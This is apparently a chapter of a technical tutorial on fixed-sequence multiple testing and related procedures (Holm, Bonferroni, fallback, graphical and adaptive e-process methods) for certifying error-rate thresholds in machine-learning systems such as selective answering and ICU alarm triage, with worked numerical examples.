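### When a correction is worth paying for

Operators can avoid the correction when they know roughly which settings are safest. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing annotation work between language models and people, avoids it for pairs of thresholds by relying on the risk rising with both. Fixed-sequence testing also needs an order, and it stops at the first failure. It is valid for any order fixed in advance, but a poor order can make it stop before it reaches a useful setting.

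Many choices have no natural order. Suppose an operator is comparing 20 prompts for the same model, and only two keep the error rate under 10%. Fixed-sequence testing in a random order starts with one of those two 10% of the time, and otherwise usually stops at the first prompt without certifying any. Bonferroni's correction tests all 20 regardless of order. With 1,000 questions and the exact binomial test, it certifies a prompt with a true error rate of 6% about 98% of the time. It certifies a prompt with a rate of 8% about 30% of the time, compared with 81% if that prompt were the only candidate.

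The correction also helps when the safe settings are not consecutive in a known order. For example, a cluster of confident mistakes can make a middle threshold fail between two that pass. Holm's procedure is then the better default because it requires no extra assumption and always certifies at least as many thresholds as Bonferroni's.

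## Why does testing in a fixed order control the chance of any false acceptance?

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures limit false acceptances by making individual tests stricter. Fixed-sequence testing runs every test at the full delta, no matter how many candidates are on the list, but the operator must stop at the first candidate that fails and can't certify any later one, even if its results look good.

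### The algorithm

Before looking at any calibration labels, the operator lists the candidate thresholds in the order in which to test them: λ₁, λ₂, and so on up to λ_N. The usual order starts with the smallest threshold, which releases the fewest answers. The procedure is then:

1. Compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that the risk at λ₁ exceeds alpha.
2. If the p-value is at most delta, certify λ₁ and test λ₂ in the same way, again at level delta.
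3. Continue down the list until a candidate fails or the list ends.
4. Return every candidate that passed before the first failure.

If λ₁ fails, the procedure certifies nothing. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, tells the user to stop at the first "acceptance". This term can be confusing because it refers to accepting the null hypothesis, which means the test failed.

When upper confidence bounds replace p-values, the same procedure is rule B applied to a fixed list. Einbinder and colleagues used the match between bounds and p-values to extend the guarantee of Bates and colleagues from monotone risks to any risk, as long as the operator fixes the grid of candidates in advance. Software guides still divide the methods by whether the risk is monotone. For example, the *Risk Control* page in the documentation of MAPIE, a Python library, lists the framework of Bates and colleagues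 for monotone risks and Learn then Test for a wider range of risks.

The operator should use the last threshold that passed, not the first that failed. In their main text, Einbinder and colleagues describe a scan that returns the first value whose bound is not below alpha, which on a finite list is one step too far. If the safe candidates pass easily, the first to fail will usually be the first unsafe one, so this scan could pick an unsafe threshold most of the time.

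*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) includes a line of pseudocode that steps back by one. The system recommends items such as web pages, and the loss is the share of recommended items that are not good enough. The procedure starts with a strict quality cut-off of 0.99, lowers it in steps of 0.01 and computes Hoeffding's bound each time. The pseudocode initially sets the running bound to 1, so the loop ends before the first test. Starting the bound at 0 fixes this.

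### The proof

The risk at each candidate is a fixed number, so each candidate is safe or unsafe before anyone draws a calibration set. If all of them are safe, no false acceptance can happen. Otherwise, let λ_j be the first unsafe candidate on the list.

1. Suppose the procedure certifies an unsafe candidate. That candidate is either λ_j or one that comes after it.
2. The procedure reaches a candidate only by passing every candidate before it. In both cases, then, λ_j passed its test, so its p-value p_j was at most δ.
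3. The position j depends on the population and the list, but not on the calibration set. So p_j is the p-value of a single threshold fixed in advance. That threshold is unsafe, so p_j is at most δ with probability at most δ.

Putting these together,

P( at least one false acceptance ) ≤ P( p_j ≤ δ ) ≤ δ.

The operator doesn't need to know which candidate is λ_j. A false acceptance can happen only if λ_j passes its test, so it is enough to control the chance of that one error, however long the list is.

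The proof doesn't assume that risk rises with the threshold. Suppose the true risks at six thresholds are 3%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 11% and 9%, with a tolerance of 10%. Then λ_j, the first unsafe threshold, is the fifth, and the sixth is safe. The procedure will usually stop at the fifth and miss the sixth, so the system answers fewer questions than it safely could, but the guarantee still holds. The theorem for monotone risks uses the largest safe threshold in place of λ_j, and every unsafe threshold is above it because the risk is monotone. Here, the fixed order ensures that any other unsafe threshold is tested after λ_j.

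The tests don't need to be independent either. Step 3 uses only the distribution of p_j, so p_j can depend on the other p-values in any way.

Any valid test will do. Kotte runs the same scan with the Hoeffding bound, the empirical Bernstein bound and a betting test.

The guarantee holds wherever the unsafe candidates are on the list and however many there are. Statisticians call this strong control of the family-wise error rate. Barón, De and colleagues define it in *Multiple Testing in Sequential and Non-Sequential Clinical Trials* as keeping the error rate within the limit for every combination of true and false hypotheses. A procedure with only weak control keeps the error rate within the limit when all the candidates are unsafe, but may not when some are safe.

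*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) places this proof and the one for Holm's procedure in a common framework. Its argument centres on the case where the procedure has certified every safe candidate and no unsafe one. The family-wise error rate is at most δ if two conditions hold: the next step from that case makes a false acceptance with probability at most δ, and certifying more candidates never makes the remaining tests stricter. Holm's procedure meets the first condition because it tests all U unsafe candidates at δ/U each, which the union bound adds up to δ. Fixed-sequence testing meets it because it tests only λ_j, at the full δ.

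### Six thresholds worked by hand

Suppose the operator chooses six thresholds in advance that release between 100 and 600 of the 1,000 calibration answers. Alpha and delta are both 0.10, and the counts below are invented.

The first threshold releases 100 answers, 2 of them wrong. If its true selective risk were R, the chance of 2 or fewer errors would be

(1 − R)¹⁰⁰ + 100R(1 − R)⁹⁹ + 4,950R²(1 − R)⁹⁸.

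At R = 0.0523, the three terms are about 0.0046, 0.0256 and 0.0700, which add up to 0.10. The Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore 0.052. The other rows need more terms but work the same way:

| Released | Wrong | Observed selective risk | Upper bound at level 0.10 | p-value against 10% | Upper bound at level 0.10/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.052 | 0.0019 | 0.075 |
| 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.052 | 0.00015 | 0.067 |
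| 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.059 | 0.00009 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| 500 | 45 | 9.0% | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.121 |
| 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.107 |

Fixed-sequence testing passes the first four thresholds. The fifth would have passed with at most 40 errors, but it fails because its bound of 0.109 exceeds the tolerance, even though its observed error rate does not. The procedure stops without testing the sixth, and the operator can release 400 answers.

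Rule A, which takes the largest threshold that passes anywhere on the list, picks 600, because 0.096 is within the tolerance. Bonferroni's correction uses the last column and picks 300. Holm's procedure also picks 300, because after certifying the thresholds with the three smallest p-values, it stops at the next p-value, 0.052, which is above 0.10/3, or about 0.033.

So on these data, fixed-sequence testing releases a third more answers than Bonferroni's correction, with the same guarantee. Rule A's choice of 600 doesn't have that guarantee.

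Bonferroni's correction can sometimes certify more thresholds than fixed-sequence testing. If 6 of the first 100 answers were wrong instead of 2, with all the other rows unchanged, the first p-value would be 0.12. Fixed-sequence testing would then stop at the first test and certify nothing, while Bonferroni's correction would still certify the thresholds that release 200 and 300 answers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing did better in several experiments. In one, a model predicted the medical spending of American households and withheld its least certain predictions. With about 3,900 households for calibration, the share of predictions withheld was about 5 percentage points lower under fixed-sequence testing than under the stricter methods. In their simulation with 1,000 thresholds, fixed-sequence testing certified thresholds at a tolerance of 15%, while Bonferroni's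 correction certified none. At 20% the two methods reached the same threshold, and at 10% neither certified any. The safe thresholds in that simulation were in the middle of the range, so a scan that began at either end would probably have failed its first test.

### How often a false acceptance happens

The proof gives an upper limit of delta. The exact error rate is the probability that the procedure reaches λ_j and λ_j then passes:

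P( at least one false acceptance ) = P( p₁ ≤ δ, p₂ ≤ δ, …, p_j ≤ δ ).

Angelopoulos and colleagues state this result as P(p_j ≤ δ), without the condition that the earlier candidates also pass. The two are equal if the earlier candidates pass whenever λ_j does, which is nearly true when the safe candidates are well within the tolerance. Otherwise, the exact chance of a false acceptance is lower than P(p_j ≤ δ). In an extreme case, if the first threshold releases only 10 answers, it can't pass a 10% tolerance even with no errors, so the procedure never certifies any threshold. The chance of a false acceptance is then zero, although p_j on its own may still fall below δ in some samples.

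Suppose, in the six-threshold example, that the first four thresholds are safe and always pass, and that the fifth is unsafe. The fifth passes with at most 40 errors among 500 answers. The family-wise error rate then depends only on the fifth threshold's true risk:

| True risk at the fifth threshold | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 7.5% |
| 11% | 1.6% |
| 12% | 0.25% |

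The chance of a false acceptance is close to delta only when the first unsafe candidate is barely unsafe. Even then it is 7.5% here rather than 10%, because errors come in whole numbers. Allowing a 41st error would raise it to 10.01%, just over the limit. This gap shrinks with larger samples or graded losses, because p-values can then take more values. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance is exactly delta if λ_j has a uniformly distributed p-value, again provided that the earlier candidates pass.

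Bonferroni's correction leaves more of delta unused. It tests each threshold at a level of 0.10/6, so the fifth threshold passes only with at most 35 errors, which happens in 1.2% of samples when its true risk is just above 10%. If the sixth threshold is also unsafe, it can raise the chance of a false acceptance above 1.2%, but both thresholds are tested on the same 500 answers, so they often pass or fail together.

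### Every certified threshold is safe at once

The main theorem in *Learn then Test* applies to any procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate within delta, including Bonferroni's, Holm's and fixed-sequence testing. If the p-values are valid, then

P( R(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the procedure certifies nothing, the condition counts as true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure makes no false acceptance, so every certified threshold is safe, including whichever one the operator picks.

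The operator may therefore use the same calibration data to choose among the certified thresholds. In the example, these thresholds release 100, 200, 300 and 400 answers. Most operators would take 400, but one might notice that the last hundred answers contain 18 of the 30 errors and choose 300 instead. Reusing the data this way would normally require a correction, but here the guarantee already covers all four thresholds together.

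The guarantee for that choice is still a risk of at most 10%. The table gives a bound of 0.059 for the threshold that releases 300, but that bound holds with 90% probability only for a threshold fixed in advance. An operator who picks that threshold because its results look good can't promise users a risk of at most 5.9%.

Operators need to control the family-wise error rate, not a weaker measure such as the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016) studies procedures that limit this share. A 10% limit would allow, for instance, 2 unsafe thresholds among 20 certified ones. A scientist who follows up all 20 results may accept that, but an operator uses only one threshold, usually the largest, and the largest certified thresholds are often the most likely to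 be unsafe.

### Why testing has to stop at the first failure

The procedure must not skip the fifth threshold in the example, even though the sixth would pass on its own. Step 2 of the proof would then fail, because the procedure could certify the sixth threshold without λ_j ever passing.

The effect on the error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose the first four thresholds always pass, and the true risk is just above 10% both among the 500 answers that the fifth threshold releases and among the 100 that the sixth adds. The fifth passes with at most 40 errors in 500, and the sixth with at most 50 in 600. The chance of a false acceptance depends on what the operator does:

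| Procedure | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| Test all six in order and stop at the first failure | 7.5% |
| Leave the fifth off the list from the start | 9.6% |
| Drop the fifth only if it fails, then test the sixth | 11.3% |

The third procedure exceeds the 10% limit with only two unsafe thresholds, even though they share most of their answers. The excess grows with more unsafe thresholds or less overlap between them.

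The second and third rows are consistent because the guarantee describes how a procedure behaves over all the calibration sets it might be given. An operator who never listed the fifth threshold could certify the sixth from the same data with the same test. If the operator always omits the fifth, the first false acceptance can happen only when the sixth passes. If the operator omits the fifth only after it fails, the first false acceptance could also happen at the fifth, because in other samples it would have passed and the operator would have kept it. For the same reason, an operator can't delete a failed candidate from the list afterwards on the grounds that it was an odd choice.

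An operator can plan to skip one failed threshold and stop at the second failure, provided every test runs at δ/2 instead of δ. Testing ends by the time two unsafe candidates have failed, so a false acceptance requires at least one of the first two unsafe candidates to pass. Each passes with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound the chance of any false acceptance is at most δ. In the example, each test would run at 0.05. The fourth threshold, with a p-value of 0.052, would narrowly fail, and the fifth would also fail, ending the test sequence. The operator could then release only 300 answers.

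### Why the calibration labels can't set the order

Reordering the candidates after seeing the results invalidates step 3 of the proof. If the order depends on the calibration data, a different sample could change which unsafe candidate comes first. The position j is then random, and p_j is no longer the p-value of a single threshold fixed in advance. The binary search in SGR has the same problem.

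The worst choice, though a natural one, is to sort the candidates by p-value and test the most promising first. If the operator then tests them at the full delta and stops at the first failure, the procedure certifies every candidate whose p-value is at most delta, so sorting removes the protection entirely. In the example, the sorted list would be 300, 200, 100, 400, 600 and 500. The first five would pass, and the operator would release 600 answers, just as under rule A.

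Holm's procedure also sorts hypotheses by p-value, but it compensates by using stricter significance levels. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* also distinguishes procedures that sort by p-value from those that use an order set in advance.

The problem extends beyond thresholds. Chakraborty, Lee and Katsevich (2026), in *Comparing three learn-then-test paradigms in a multivariate normal means problem*, consider procedures that learn some structure from data and then use it to test many hypotheses. If the same data serve for both stages, the procedure needs a correction for selection bias. An order of candidates is one such structure. (The phrase "learn then test" has a different sense here. In the framework of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the part learned first is the model.)

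An operator can avoid the correction by getting the order from somewhere else, such as common sense, the training data or a separate set of labelled examples.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

Fixed-sequence testing comes from medical statistics, where a single trial often tests several claims about a drug. A company might test a high dose, then a medium dose, then a low one, and claim an effect for each dose until one fails. If the medium dose fails, the company can't claim that the low dose works, even if the low dose has a p-value of 0.001. Companies accept this because the most important claim gets the full error level, however many others follow it.

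Peter Bauer reviewed multiple testing in clinical trials in 1991. Willi Maurer, Ludwig Hothorn and Walter Lehmacher argued for ordering hypotheses in advance in 1995, and Barón and colleagues credit them with the fixed-sequence method. Peter Westfall and Alok Krishen developed it further in 2001, along with "gatekeeper" procedures, in which the tests of one group of hypotheses must succeed before testing moves to the next group.

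In 2003, Brian Wiens published the "fallback" procedure, a version of fixed-sequence testing that can continue after a failure. It gives each hypothesis its own share of the error level from the start, and passes that share on when the hypothesis succeeds. A later hypothesis can therefore still succeed after an earlier failure, but the first hypothesis no longer gets the full level. Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues cite Wiens for fixed-sequence testing itself, but *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) describes his procedure as a modification of it.

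"Sequential" has two meanings in this literature. Much of the work by Barón and colleagues concerns trials in which patients arrive over time and the researchers may stop early. In fixed-sequence testing, all the data can be collected before the first test, and "sequence" refers only to the order in which the hypotheses are tested.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the method to the calibration of machine-learning models in *Learn then Test*, which they first circulated in 2021 and published in the June 2025 issue of The Annals of Applied Statistics. They note that medical statisticians designed the graph-based relatives of fixed-sequence testing for trials with perhaps two major and two minor outcomes, but their own experiments on images used a grid of 1,001 thresholds. With that many thresholds, Bonferroni's correction would test each one at about 0.0001, while fixed-sequence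 testing still uses 0.10.

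## How should the order and the starting point be chosen?

Any order fixed in advance keeps the guarantee, but testing in a poor order can leave no threshold certified. With selective risk, the natural starting point is the smallest threshold, which often cannot pass its test because it releases too few answers.

With alpha and delta both at 0.10, 20 released answers with no errors give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 0.109. This exceeds alpha, so the threshold fails and testing stops, even though larger thresholds might pass easily. The threshold would pass with 22 error-free answers.

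### Starting with enough answers

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, had this problem with hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Most of these alarms are false, so their system silences an alarm when a model gives it a low enough probability of being real. Silencing an alarm corresponds to releasing an answer, and the risk is the share of silenced alarms that were real. At a 5% tolerance, a scan up from the smallest threshold stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs. The smallest threshold silenced no alarms, so its bound was 1.

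Syed and Yasaei conclude that fixed-sequence testing has no power on this task, because the thresholds that can pass form an interval in the middle of the list. They use Bonferroni's correction instead. The position of the interval is a good reason to start testing inside it, but a weak reason to abandon the method. At their delta of 0.05, the first threshold tested would pass if it silenced 59 alarms without an error. Under Bonferroni's correction for their 885 candidates, a threshold would have to silence 191 without an error.

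The simplest remedy is to skip every threshold that releases fewer than a minimum number of answers. The minimum has to suit the test. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 25, which was enough for their 15% tolerance, where a threshold passes with 15 answers if none are wrong. At a 10% tolerance, a threshold with 25 answers passes only if all of them are right.

Kotte set the minimum at 20 answers, which is too low for the tests in that paper. At a 10% tolerance, even with no errors, it takes 49 answers to pass Kotte's betting test, 71 to pass the empirical Bernstein test and 150 to pass the Hoeffding test. A scan can therefore succeed only if the first eligible threshold releases many more than 20 answers, for instance when many scores lie close together. Kotte attributes the small number of certifications to the models' high error rates, which is surely the main reason. The low minimum may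 also have prevented some certifications, and it may account for part of the gap between the three bounds.

The operator also has to allow for a few errors at the start. This table gives the chance that the first threshold passes the exact binomial test, with alpha and delta at 0.10:

| Answers released at the first threshold | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 2% | Chance of passing if the true risk is 5% |
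|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 64% | 32% |
| 38 | 1 | 82% | 43% |
| 52 | 2 | 91% | 51% |
| 100 | 5 | 98% | 62% |
| 200 | 14 | over 99% | 92% |

A scan that starts at a larger threshold never tests the smaller ones. If the model is reliable only on its 60 most confident answers, a scan that starts at 200 will probably certify nothing, while one that starts at 60 might succeed. This matters little to most operators, because they want the largest safe threshold. They can start where they expect the strongest evidence and test only larger thresholds from there.

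### What the calibration scores may decide

Which thresholds meet a minimum count depends on the calibration set, because a different thousand questions would give different counts. Kotte defends the rule by conditioning on the calibration scores, treating them as fixed and only the losses as random. The rule doesn't use labels, so fixing the scores also fixes the list of eligible thresholds. Kotte also states a lemma that, given the scores, the losses of the released answers are independent and identically distributed.

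Errors among the released answers are independent but not identically distributed, because an answer with a low uncertainty score is usually less likely to be wrong than one with a high score. Suppose a threshold releases two kinds of answer in equal proportion. Those with lower scores are never wrong, and those with higher scores are wrong just over 20% of the time. The selective risk is just over 10%, so the threshold is unsafe. With 400 released answers, the exact binomial test allows 31 errors, and this threshold passes in about 7.5% of calibration sets. The chance of passing is about 16% if 215 of the 400 answers happen to be of the safer kind, and about 6% if the split is even.

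So the 10% limit holds for a threshold fixed in advance, given only the number of answers it releases, but it does not hold for every possible set of scores. The scores contain some information about how favourable the sample is, so a rule that uses them can favour thresholds for which the sample happens to be favourable, even without using any labels.

The effect is small for a minimum count. It arises only when an unsafe threshold releases close to the minimum number of answers, so that some calibration sets test it and others skip to the next threshold. If the risk never falls as the threshold rises, the guarantee still holds, because a calibration set that skips the smaller threshold has few of the safer answers which that threshold releases, and this makes the next test harder to pass.

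An operator can avoid this issue by using scores from other questions, which need no labels, to set the thresholds. For example, the operator could run the model on a few thousand such questions and set the first threshold so that the model releases answers to 10% of them. At that threshold, the model will release about 100 answers on 1,000 calibration questions. The operator tests the threshold whatever the exact count is.

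Scores from separate data also help in spacing the thresholds. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on detecting unusual images, every score lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only 9 of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1 fell in that range. They rescaled the score by hand and note that they could have used the training data to do this.

Kotte's paper includes a note on an earlier version of its pipeline that made several of these mistakes. That version searched the whole grid without stopping at the first failure, and the grid's endpoints depended on the data. If the endpoints are the lowest and highest calibration scores, for example, the tenth threshold differs from sample to sample, so there is no longer a fixed first unsafe candidate, which the proof requires. The earlier version also allowed negative stakes in the betting test. With a negative stake, the gambler's wealth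 grows when losses are high, so a threshold could pass because it was unsafe. Kotte corrected all three mistakes and reports only results from the corrected version.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar compromise when they compared their method with several rival scoring methods. For some of the rivals, they set the cut-offs at quantiles of the calibration scores. They described the resulting tests as having only a nominal level and checked the error rates on separate data.

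### Several starting points

An operator who doesn't know where the safe thresholds are can start from several points on the list. With k starting points, each scan tests at level δ/k and moves along the list until its first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a coarse, evenly spaced set of about 20 starting points.

The proof combines two earlier ones. For each starting point, the first unsafe threshold at or after it is fixed in advance, and the scan from that point can accept an unsafe threshold only if this one passes. Each of these thresholds passes with probability at most δ/k, so by the union bound the probability of any false acceptance is at most δ.

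Splitting the error level between two scans can reduce the number of answers released. In the six-threshold example worked by hand, a single scan at 0.10 reached 400 answers. Two scans, starting at 100 and 300 answers, each test at 0.05. The threshold that releases 400 answers has a p-value of 0.052, so it narrowly fails, and the operator can release only 300. But in the variant where 6 of the first 100 answers are wrong and a single scan certifies nothing, the scan that starts at 300 still succeeds.

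In the simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues with 5,000 examples and 1,000 thresholds, the risk curve was shaped like a V, with safe thresholds only near the middle. Each example's losses at neighbouring thresholds were strongly correlated, as they would be in a real system. This is the largest threshold that each method certified, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 15% | Tolerance 20% |
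|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence testing | none | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Bonferroni | none | none | 0.56 |
| Observed risk below the tolerance, no guarantee | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Fixed-sequence testing succeeded at 15% only because it started near the middle. With 20 starting points, each test would run at level 0.005, compared with 0.0001 under Bonferroni's correction for 1,000 thresholds. With 5,000 examples, the higher level narrows the simple Hoeffding margin only from 3.0 to 2.3 percentage points, which matters mainly when the bottom of the V is barely below the tolerance.

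The differences were also small on real photographs. In the experiment that limited false labels to 50%, the median photograph got six labels under fixed-sequence testing, whether it used one starting point or several, and five under Bonferroni's correction. At the 99.9th percentile, the numbers were 26 with one starting point, 25 with several and 24 under Bonferroni.

### Passing on unused budget: the fallback procedure

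Separate scans waste part of delta. If the first scan passes everything up to the second starting point, the two shares could be combined from there on. The fallback procedure does this by testing each threshold at its own share of delta, plus the whole level used for the previous threshold if that one passed.

The table below applies the procedure to the same six thresholds, each with an equal share of 0.10/6, or about 0.017. The last two columns are for the variant in which the first threshold has 6 errors and a p-value of 0.12:

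| Released | p-value | Level | Result | Level in the variant | Result in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.017 | passes | 0.017 | fails |
| 200 | 0.00015 | 0.033 | passes | 0.017 | passes |
| 300 | 0.00009 | 0.050 | passes | 0.033 | passes |
| 400 | 0.052 | 0.067 | passes | 0.050 | fails |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.083 | fails | 0.017 | fails |
| 600 | 0.055 | 0.017 | fails | 0.017 | fails |

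On the original data, the operator can release 400 answers, the same number as with a single scan at the full delta. In the variant, the operator can still release 300, whereas a single scan would have certified nothing.

This is safe because, until the first false acceptance, every unsafe threshold tested has failed and passed nothing on. An unsafe threshold's level can therefore include only its own share and the shares of the safe thresholds since the previous unsafe one. These groups of shares don't overlap, so the levels of all the unsafe thresholds add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of accepting any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ.

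Equal shares are rarely the best choice. An operator could give 0.05 to the threshold that releases 100 answers, 0.05 to the one that releases 300 and nothing to the others. On the original data, the level rises to 0.10 at 300 answers and stays there, so the threshold that releases 400 passes. Two separate scans from the same starting points stopped at 300. In this example, passing on the budget removes the whole disadvantage of a second starting point.

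### Graphs

Frank Bretz and colleagues generalised these procedures in 2009. In their scheme, each candidate i is a point in a graph and starts with a budget δᵢ, and the budgets add up to δ. An arrow from candidate i to candidate j has a weight gᵢⱼ, the fraction of i's budget that j receives if i passes. The weights leaving each candidate add up to at most 1.

When candidate i passes, the procedure removes it from the graph and updates every remaining candidate j and every remaining arrow from k to j:

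- δⱼ becomes δⱼ + δᵢgᵢⱼ
- gₖⱼ becomes (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢgᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢgᵢₖ)

The second rule redirects arrows that pointed to the removed candidate, so they now lead where that candidate's own arrows led. The denominator accounts for budget that would have gone from k to i and straight back. Testing continues until no remaining candidate has a p-value at or below its budget.

In the graph for fixed-sequence testing, the whole budget starts on the first candidate, and an arrow of weight 1 runs from each candidate to the next. The fallback procedure has the same arrows but divides the starting budget among the candidates. Holm's procedure starts with equal budgets and has arrows of equal weight from each candidate to all the others.

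A graph can also start at a promising threshold in the middle and spread outwards. In the six-threshold example, suppose the operator puts the whole 0.10 on the threshold that releases 300 answers. If it passes, half of that budget goes to the threshold at 200 and half to the one at 400. If either of those passes, its budget goes to the other. The threshold at 300 passes. The one at 400 then fails at 0.05, because its p-value is 0.052. But the one at 200 passes and its 0.05 moves to 400, which now has a budget of 0.10 and passes. A threshold that fails in a graph can therefore be tested again if it receives more budget.

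For a single threshold, the graph is more elaborate than necessary, because a scan from 300 upwards would have reached the same answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues advise putting most of the initial budget on the candidates most likely to pass, and arranging the arrows so that when one passes, its budget goes to its neighbours. They designed their own graphs by hand and leave open which graphs are best.

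### Learning the order from separate data

If nobody knows which candidates are promising, the operator can split the labelled examples into two parts, compute p-values on one part, sort the candidates by them, and run fixed-sequence testing on the other part. The guarantee holds because the order is fixed before the test data are used. It would be lost if the same data were used for both sorting and testing.

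*Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) uses this approach for a system that decides which further kinds of input to acquire before making a prediction. The method uses one half of the calibration data to set the order and the other half for certification. Each of several groups of cases has its own ordered list, so the method divides delta equally among the lists.

Setting aside a pilot set to choose the order leaves fewer questions for the test. In the running example, a threshold that releases 400 of 1,000 answers passes with up to 31 errors, or 7.75%. If the operator sets aside 200 questions, about 320 released answers remain, and the limit is 24 errors, or 7.5%. Setting aside half leaves 200 released answers and a limit of 14 errors, or 7.0%. A small pilot set therefore lowers the allowed error rate only slightly, but it also gives a less reliable order.

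Syed and Yasaei measured a related trade-off for the grid. Their full grid combined 59 thresholds on the alarm's probability with 15 on a second score, which made 885 candidates. They ran their system on 15 combinations of data split and random seed, at a 5% tolerance:

| Grid | Labelled data used to certify | Runs that certified a setting |
|---|---|---|
| 885 candidates, fixed in advance | both partitions | 11 of 15 |
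| 885 candidates, fixed in advance | one partition | 1 of 15 |
| Chosen on the other partition | one partition | 8 of 15 |
| 59 candidates, fixed in advance | both partitions | 14 of 15 |
| 59 candidates, fixed in advance | one partition | 6 of 15 |

They emphasise the rise from 1 to 8, which shows how much a well-chosen grid helps when the certification data are the same. But using all the data with the original 885 candidates did better still, and the 59-candidate grid did best, so dropping the second score in advance helped more than learning a grid from half of the labels.

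### When the order makes the difference

Lee and colleagues tested learned orders on PriceCheck, a language-model system that decides whether to release an answer to a competition mathematics problem. The system runs checks on the answer, such as solving the problem again and comparing results. Each check has a "price" consisting of three numbers: how often it agrees with right answers, how often it agrees with wrong ones, and how much it costs to run. A schedule specifies which checks to run and when to release the answer, and the main grid has 23 schedules.

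The pool held several answers to each problem, and answers to the same problem are not independent, so for this comparison Lee and colleagues kept one randomly chosen answer per problem in the calibration set. They repeated the random choice 20 times on each of 15 data splits, giving 300 cells. At a 1.5% tolerance and a delta of 0.05, Bonferroni's correction certified no schedule in any cell. Fixed-sequence testing certified a schedule in 23 cells when the order came from prices fitted on separate problems, and in 22 when the prices came from a different benchmark.

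These rates are low, under 8%, and the 300 cells reuse the same pool of answers, so they are worth far fewer than 300 independent trials. The sample sizes explain most of the result. At a 1.5% tolerance, a test at the full 0.05 level requires 199 released answers without an error, while Bonferroni's correction for 23 schedules requires 406. The whole pool covered only 492 problems, and one of the main schedules released answers to 390 of them, too few to pass with Bonferroni's correction. At a 0.5% tolerance, even a test at the full level requires 598 error-free answers, more than the pool could supply, so no order could have succeeded.

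Lee and colleagues removed the problems used to fit the first set of prices from both the calibration and the test data. The second set came from another benchmark and did almost as well, which suggests that an order can transfer between datasets even when the error rates don't. If an order transfers badly, the procedure certifies less, but the guarantee still holds.

The operator can also use any information from outside the calibration set to choose the grid, the starting points and the budgets, including training data, earlier versions of the model, published benchmarks and their own judgement. Labelled examples used for these choices can't then be added to the calibration set to make the final test stronger.

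Lee and colleagues also estimated how designing the grid on separate data affects certification. In each of 20 repeats, they chose the schedules on a third of the problems, certified on another third and measured the error rate on the last. At the 1.5% tolerance, they certified a schedule in 10 of the 20 repeats, whereas the fixed grid had succeeded on all 15 main splits. Part of the drop comes from smaller calibration sets, which averaged about 690 answers instead of more than 1,100.

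### Choosing tests as the data arrive

These methods all fix the sample size in advance. Adaptive Learn then Test instead collects data in rounds and uses the results so far to decide what to test next. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, present it as a way to reduce the amount of labelling.

It relies on *e-processes*, which generalise the gambler's wealth from the betting bound. Like that wealth, the e-process of an unsafe candidate has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Dividing 1 by its highest value so far gives a p-value that, unlike an ordinary one, stays valid however often the operator looks at it.

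The method works in rounds:

1. Every candidate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. A rule called the acquisition policy picks which candidates to run on the next examples, based on all earlier results.
3. The operator updates the wealth of those candidates.
4. A procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Bonferroni's, decides which candidates to certify.
5. The operator stops when the result is good enough or the money runs out.

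With 20 prompts for the same model, and alpha and delta both at 0.10, a prompt passes under Bonferroni's correction when its wealth reaches 200. At the full stake of 1, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so a prompt that makes no errors passes after 56 answers. Each wrong answer cuts the wealth to a tenth, which undoes about 24 right ones. After a few dozen answers per prompt, the operator can drop the prompts that are clearly losing wealth and use the remaining evaluations on those with the most.

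The savings depend on being able to collect data for one candidate at a time. This isn't possible for thresholds on a single uncertainty score, because one labelled question gives the loss at every threshold. Syed and Yasaei make this point about their alarms, where they scored all 885 candidates on a single fixed sample. They note that in that setting, adaptive Learn then Test with a non-adaptive policy reduces to the ordinary version. An operator with one score can still benefit from stopping early if the labels arrive gradually.

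An operator who borrows a method from this literature also needs to check which error measure it controls. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to choose which hypothesis to sample next, and its guarantee holds at any stopping time. But the guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which doesn't protect an operator who deploys a single setting.

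*AnyRank* (2026), on ranking policies from trials that arrive one at a time, uses Bonferroni's correction as a baseline, on the grounds that Holm's procedure and fixed sequences, though generally more efficient on a fixed batch, have no simple extension to sequential data. That seems too pessimistic for thresholds on one score, because the operator can run an e-process for every threshold on the same stream of labels and certify them in a fixed order as each reaches 1/δ. A false acceptance still requires the first unsafe threshold in that order to reach 1/δ, which has a probability of at most δ. A fixed order is harder to use when every candidate needs its own runs, as prompts do, because a bad first prompt could use up the whole budget without ever passing.

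## How are several settings, models or error rates certified together?

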